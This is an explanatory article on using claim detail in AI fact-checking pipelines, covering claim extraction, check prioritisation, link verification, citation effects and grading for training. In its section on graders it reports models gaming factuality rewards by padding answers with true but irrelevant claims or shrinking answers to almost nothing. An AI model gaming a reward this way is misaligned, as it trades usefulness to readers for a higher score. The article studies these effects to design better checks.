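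Checking whether a reference recurs across separate answers can also measure uncertainty, but only if the answers are independent. In the conversations Fan and colleagues studied, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later. The model could see its earlier answers and reused its own mistakes, so a reference's recurrence within one conversation is not evidence that it is real.

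## How should a fact-checking pipeline use detail?

A fact-checking pipeline should use detail to decide which claims to check and how to check them, but not to decide whether a claim is false. A typical pipeline extracts claims from an answer, chooses which ones to check, tests whether the cited sources exist, tests whether they support the claims, and gives a verdict. The quicker tests come first, so the pipeline confirms that a paper exists before examining what it says.

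### Extracting claims

At this step, the pipeline has to keep each detail attached to the right statement. A source might support only part of "Traffic inside the zone fell by 31.4% within a year", which includes the fall, its size and the period. If the pipeline drops the percentage, later steps will approve a claim the answer didn't make.

Programs extract claims inconsistently. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used VeriScore, a program that extracts checkable claims and searches the web for evidence. When they ran it twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 extracted claims, and both judged that 24 were not claims.

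Detail affects which statements count as checkable. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written misinformation, uses an AI judge to score how checkable an article is. Pure opinion scores 1 out of 5, and an article dominated by named figures, statistics or events scores 4. The score is a reasonable measure of how much a checker can look up, but a poor measure of risk. Under the judge's instructions, vague rhetoric presents "no verification task", yet a statement like "most doctors now reject this treatment" can be both false and harmful. A pipeline should keep such statements and mark them as hard to check, because if it discards them at the start, it will never count them as errors.

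A pipeline also needs a rule for answers that contain nothing to check. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore often extracted no claims from one model's answers. That model's average precision on general questions was 10% when the researchers scored those answers as zero, and 78% when they left them out.

### Choosing what to check

Journalists had to choose which claims to check long before chatbots existed. Hassan, Arslan and colleagues described ClaimBuster, a program that ranks sentences by how much they deserve a fact-check, in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (2017). They paid people to label more than 20,000 sentences from US presidential debates as non-factual, factual but unimportant, or worth checking. Numbers appeared in 45% of the sentences worth checking and 6% of the non-factual ones.

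That is a likelihood ratio of 7.5 for distinguishing important factual claims from opinions. The labels did not record whether any claim was true, so the ratio does not apply to telling true claims from false ones. "Over a million and a quarter Americans are HIV-positive" was worth checking, whether true or false, because the public would want to know.

More recent work defines check-worthiness mainly by consequences. Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026), in *MultiCW*, a collection of 123,722 texts in 16 languages, count a claim as check-worthy if it is significant, controversial, likely to influence people or made by an influential source. Their examples show that this depends little on detail, since "Global warming is a hoax" is check-worthy without a number or name, while "The shop on 5th Street closes at 9 PM" gives a place and a time but is not check-worthy. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*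 (2026), a set of shared research tasks, similarly treats check-worthiness as a way to decide where human effort should go, and has a separate task for verifying claims about numbers and times.

Classifiers trained on such data could work badly on AI answers. Hyben and colleagues took their formal examples of claims not worth checking from Wikipedia because they considered its contents common knowledge. Chatbots often write in the same style, so a classifier might learn to skip a chatbot's biography even if it contains an invented prize. One trained on ClaimBuster's debates might instead favour any sentence with a number, and neither classifier would have learned which claims tend to be false.

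It is therefore better to estimate importance and risk separately, then combine them with the cost of checking:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{probability that the claim is false} \times \text{harm if it is}}{\text{cost of checking it}}.$$

Detail can affect how much harm an error does and how easy a claim is to check. A wrong dose does more harm than a wrong adjective, and an exact date is easier to look up than a reputation.

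### One batch, three uses of detail

Suppose a pipeline has extracted 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A grounded claim here is one with a retrieved source, whether or not that source supports it.

| Type of claim | Claims | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, ungrounded | 100 | 22 | 22.0% |
| Detailed, grounded | 300 | 8 | 2.7% |
| Vague, ungrounded | 150 | 14 | 9.3% |
| Vague, grounded | 450 | 6 | 1.3% |

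If the pipeline rejects all 400 detailed claims, it removes 30 false claims and 370 true ones, and lets 20 false vague claims through. Rejecting every ungrounded claim would work better, because it would remove 36 false claims and only 214 true ones.

Detail is more useful for deciding which claims to check. The next table shows how many false claims a perfect checker would find, on average, in 100 checks.

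| Claims checked | False claims found |
|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 5 |
| 100 of the detailed claims | 7.5 |
| 100 of the ungrounded claims | 14.4 |
| The 100 detailed, ungrounded claims | 22 |

Most of the improvement comes from grounding, but detail helps the checker choose among the ungrounded claims. With time for 250 checks, the checker could cover every ungrounded claim and find 36 false ones without considering detail.

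The odds ratios for detail within each grounding group are

$$\text{ungrounded: } \frac{22/78}{14/136} \approx 2.7, \qquad \text{grounded: } \frac{8/292}{6/444} \approx 2.0.$$

Detail is associated with error in both grounded and ungrounded claims, as we would expect if it were evidence of error on its own. The ratio is higher for ungrounded claims, as we would expect if detail mattered more when grounding is missing, but this difference could easily be chance. The ratio for ungrounded claims is 1.35 times the ratio for grounded claims, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 4.9. Under either explanation, a checker can start with detailed, ungrounded claims because they have the highest error rate.

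Using detail to decide which claims to check first is safe even if detailed claims are no more likely to be false. In that case, 14.4% of ungrounded claims would be false whether detailed or vague, so checking the 100 detailed ones would find about 14 errors, the same as checking any other 100. Rejecting claims because they are detailed would still discard hundreds of true ones.

The time it takes to check a claim can change which claims should be checked first. Suppose a detailed claim takes two minutes to check and a vague one takes ten. A checker would find about 6.6 errors in an hour spent on detailed, ungrounded claims, 0.8 in an hour on detailed, grounded ones and 0.6 in an hour on vague, ungrounded ones. The detailed, grounded claims move up to second, although they are less than a third as likely to be false as the vague, ungrounded ones.

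A checker that always followed this order might never reach the vague claims. Its records would contain only errors in detailed claims, which would seem to confirm that detail signals error. Checking some claims at random would reveal errors the checker would otherwise miss and provide the data needed to estimate how much detail helps predict errors.

### Testing whether cited things exist

Detail is most useful at this step, because a program can look up a DOI, a case citation or a web address instead of judging how suspicious it looks. Rao and colleagues tested this with their link checker, urlhealth. It requests each page and, if the server returns a "not found" error, searches the Wayback Machine for an old copy. It then classifies the link as live, dead (the page once existed), probably invented or unknown.

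Three models answered 435 expert questions and could use the tool to check and replace their own links over several rounds. The table shows the share of links that did not work.

| Model | Without urlhealth | With urlhealth | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 26-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 79-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.4-fold |

The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain. In a more detailed breakdown, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links were dead and another 1.8% were probably invented. Together these make 2.4%, a reduction of about 7-fold. The totals for Gemini and Claude were 0.7% and 0.5%. The breakdown may include links that the models proposed and later dropped, which could explain the higher figures for GPT-5.1 and Gemini but not the lower one for Claude.

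The tool also classed 10% to 20% of links as unknown, often because a website blocked automated visits. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown links from an earlier run in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If that rate applied here, another 1% to 2% of all links would be broken.

A model also has to act on the tool's results. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. After as many as 14 rounds of correction, its final answers still contained 48 invented links, and 7.5% of its links did not work.

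A pipeline that tests only the identifiers in an answer rewards models for leaving them out, since a reference without a DOI can't fail a DOI check. If an identifier is missing, the pipeline should search for the title and authors, and mark the reference as unresolved if it finds nothing.

### Testing whether the source supports the claim

A source can exist without supporting the claim, as happened when lawyers misdescribed real court cases. To test for support, a checker can compare each detail in the claim with the source. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a prompt that tells an AI checker how to do this systematically. For a quantity, the checker must first confirm that the source concerns the same entity, attribute, event, period and population. For a quotation or statement, it must check the speaker, the words and the time separately.

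Suppose the checker is testing the claim that traffic inside London's charging zone fell by 31.4% within a year. It finds a report that traffic entering the zone fell by 18% during charging hours. The two figures measure different things, so the report neither supports nor refutes the 31.4%. A checker that compared only the numbers would wrongly call it a contradiction.

Under the prompt, a claim counts as supported only if the evidence establishes all of it. This rule is sensible, but a claim with four details can fail in more ways than a claim with one. The pipeline should therefore record which detail failed. It can then, for example, remove an unsupported percentage but keep the supported statement that traffic fell, as in the methods that make doubtful claims vaguer.

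A fact-checking pipeline also needs to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims it found no evidence for. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) tested AI checkers on 1,337 claims from 92 AI-written articles. The checkers could verify nearly 70% of the claims but misjudged or failed to assess many others, especially rare claims with little evidence. Minor dates and obscure names are often claims of this kind, so a pipeline that treats missing evidence as proof of falsehood will tend to penalise detail.

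Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore's verdicts with those of two human reviewers. Where the reviewers agreed, VeriScore was correct on about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered measured precision by about 20 percentage points.

More searching does not always help, though. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's five searches per claim returned many duplicates, and they suspect the extra results distracted the AI checker.

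### How citations can mislead checkers and readers

A citation can also make a false claim more convincing to the checker. For *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) collected 82,000 false claims, about 47,000 from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and 35,000 from science questions paired with wrong answers. They gave each claim to a model in three forms: alone, falsely attributed to a random source, and falsely attributed to a source that suited the topic. For example, one version attributed "The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998" to experts at PopCulture.com.

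The table shows how often GPT-4.1, acting as judge, decided that the model's response contained a hallucination.

| Model | No citation | Random source | Matching source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |

False citations made every model do worse. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest error rate without citations but the largest increase with them.

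These figures are hard to interpret because of how the responses were judged. The judge, GPT-4.1, had no web access and scored 75% accuracy on a separate hallucination test. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, it accepted a statement falsely attributed to *The Wall Street Journal* because the newspaper was a plausible source. In another, it marked a response as hallucinated because the source was implausible. Some of the increase for random sources may therefore come from GPT-4.1 reacting to odd citations rather than from the models endorsing the claims. A model that repeats "experts claim" may also be reporting the statement without endorsing it.

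The experiment also contained no true claims, so it can't show whether citations make a model worse at telling true claims from false ones or just more likely to accept both. That difference matters to a fact-checker, and testing for it would require adding real and false citations to both true and false claims.

A pipeline can reduce the risk by removing citations from a claim before asking a model whether the claim is true, then checking the citations separately. Another safeguard is to tell the checker to treat the claim as untrusted text and rely only on the evidence provided, as the prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* does.

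People respond to citations too. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in its answers. They randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links from a web search based on the answer, and others saw links from earlier participants' questions.

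People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though random links raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The researchers added the links after the chatbot had written each answer, so the links could not have made the answers more accurate.

Participants checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), where checking meant hovering over a link to see its address. Those who checked gave lower ratings, but this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. The experiment varied only citations, so it doesn't show whether an exact date or percentage has a similar effect.

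A pipeline that displays its results should mark which citations it has checked, because readers may otherwise find an unchecked link as reassuring as a checked one.

### Giving a verdict on the whole answer

Readers usually want to know whether they can rely on the whole answer, but a pipeline may have checked only part of it. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much a partial check shows. Suppose an answer has $n$ claims, a checker tests $b$ of them at random, and an unreliable answer contains $f$ false claims. The probability that the checker misses all of them is

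$$q = \binom{n-f}{b} \Big/ \binom{n}{b}.$$

If a share $p$ of answers contain no false claims, the probability that an answer which passes is one of them is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, $f = 2$ and five checks, confidence is 82% for an answer with 10 claims but only 53% for one with 80. To reach 80% confidence, the checker would have to test 5 of the 10 claims or 40 of the 80. Padding an answer with true statements therefore makes it more likely to pass and the pass less informative. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures in simulations, but they used labelled claims and a perfect checker, so the simulations mainly test the arithmetic.

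Using detail to choose which claims to check could make a small number of checks more informative. Suppose the 80-claim answer may contain two false claims, and that both would be among its 20 detailed, ungrounded claims. Passing five checks within that group would raise the probability that the answer is error-free to 64%, instead of 53%. But if both false claims would be elsewhere, the answer will always pass, and the probability will stay at 50%. The checker should therefore test some of the remaining claims too, and the verdict should state which kinds of claim were checked.

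### What a grader teaches a model

Developers also use fact-checkers to train models, and a model will learn to give whatever answers raise its score. Suppose a model is 95% sure of a person's full date of birth and 98% sure of the year. A grader that rewards only accuracy would score the year higher. Ellinger and Groh's score, which gives more credit for precise answers, gives the full date 0.90 and the year 0.51. If the grader then deducted half a point for naming the exact day, the full date would score only 0.40, and the model would learn to give just the year even though the full date is very probably right.

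Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw a similar effect when they trained Llama-3.1-8B. In the first stage, they generated ten answers to each question and trained the model on the one with the highest factual precision. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of correct claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. (They call this number the "detail level", although it counts vague claims as well as specific ones.)

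They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. Their full reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu R,$$

where $T$ is the number of claims, $F$ is the number of correct ones, and $R$ is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 if not. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control how much the number of correct claims and the judge's preference matter. The table shows averages over six benchmarks.

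| What the reward included | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and correct claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone leads to shorter and less detailed answers, but in this test it increased the number of correct claims. The "+1" in the first term probably helped, because it makes the term reward quantity as well as precision. An answer with one correct claim and no errors scores 0.5, while one with 49 correct claims and no errors scores 0.98.

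Rewarding the model directly for correct claims led it to pad its answers with true but less relevant statements, and the AI judge rated those answers lower. In an early experiment, a model with little information about the lawyer Leon Wildes instead listed many correct facts about immigration law. Such padding would also make random spot checks less informative.

Amatya and colleagues found related problems when they reproduced five methods of training models to be more factual. They used the same small Llama model for all five, and none gave a substantial improvement. One method, FAITH, cut biographies from an average of 27.6 claims to 0.6. It still had the highest precision, at 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but its score on a measure that also required answers to cover the subject fell from 0.33 to 0.04. FAITH's training relied on short reference answers, so this result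 shows the effect of grading that gives no credit for additional information, rather than grading that penalises specific details.

The researchers' version of Chen and colleagues' method earned more reward as it added true but irrelevant claims. Such claims appeared in 36% of its biographies, but the range was 36% to 46% across all the models that wrote long answers, so this doesn't show that the reward caused the padding. The researchers also trained their version only a tenth as much as the original.

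Some graders deliberately discourage extra detail. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a long answer a score of 1.0 if it is sufficient and has "no extra details". This may prevent padding, but it could also teach a model to leave out a useful date or source. Grading relevance separately from specificity would avoid that.

### When a false detail is costly

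In some settings, it is reasonable to be much stricter about details. A wrong dose can injure a patient, and an invented case can lead to penalties for a lawyer. Bańka and Chudziak express the decision as a threshold. If accepting something reliable is worth $V$ and accepting something unreliable costs $L$, it makes sense to accept only when the probability that it is reliable is at least

$$\frac{L}{V+L}.$$

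They apply this to whole answers, but it also works for single claims. In the batch of 1,000, it gives the largest penalty for an error at which each type of claim is still worth publishing unchecked.

| Type of claim | True claims for each false one | Publish unchecked if an error costs at most |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, ungrounded | 3.5 | 3.5 times the value of a true claim |
| Vague, ungrounded | 9.7 | 9.7 times |
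| Detailed, grounded | 36.5 | 36.5 times |
| Vague, grounded | 74 | 74 times |

If an error does 50 times as much harm as a true claim does good, only the vague, grounded claims are safe enough to publish unchecked. Detailed, grounded claims need checking even though 97% of them are true. If false details also do more harm than false generalities, the case for checking detailed claims is even stronger, because they need a stricter threshold than vague ones.

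A strict pipeline should usually check detailed claims before publication instead of deleting them. Checking all 400 would take about 13 hours at two minutes each, and a perfect checker would remove the 30 false claims and keep the 370 true ones. A hospital or law firm might reasonably spend that time. A pipeline answering a casual question about a film would do better to check a few claims and label the rest as unchecked.

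Training can follow the same principle by penalising false details heavily while giving full credit for correct ones. Under the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a grader could deduct 99 points for a wrong dose and give one point for a correct dose. This would reward a model for naming a dose when it was more than 99% confident and discourage it from doing so below that level.
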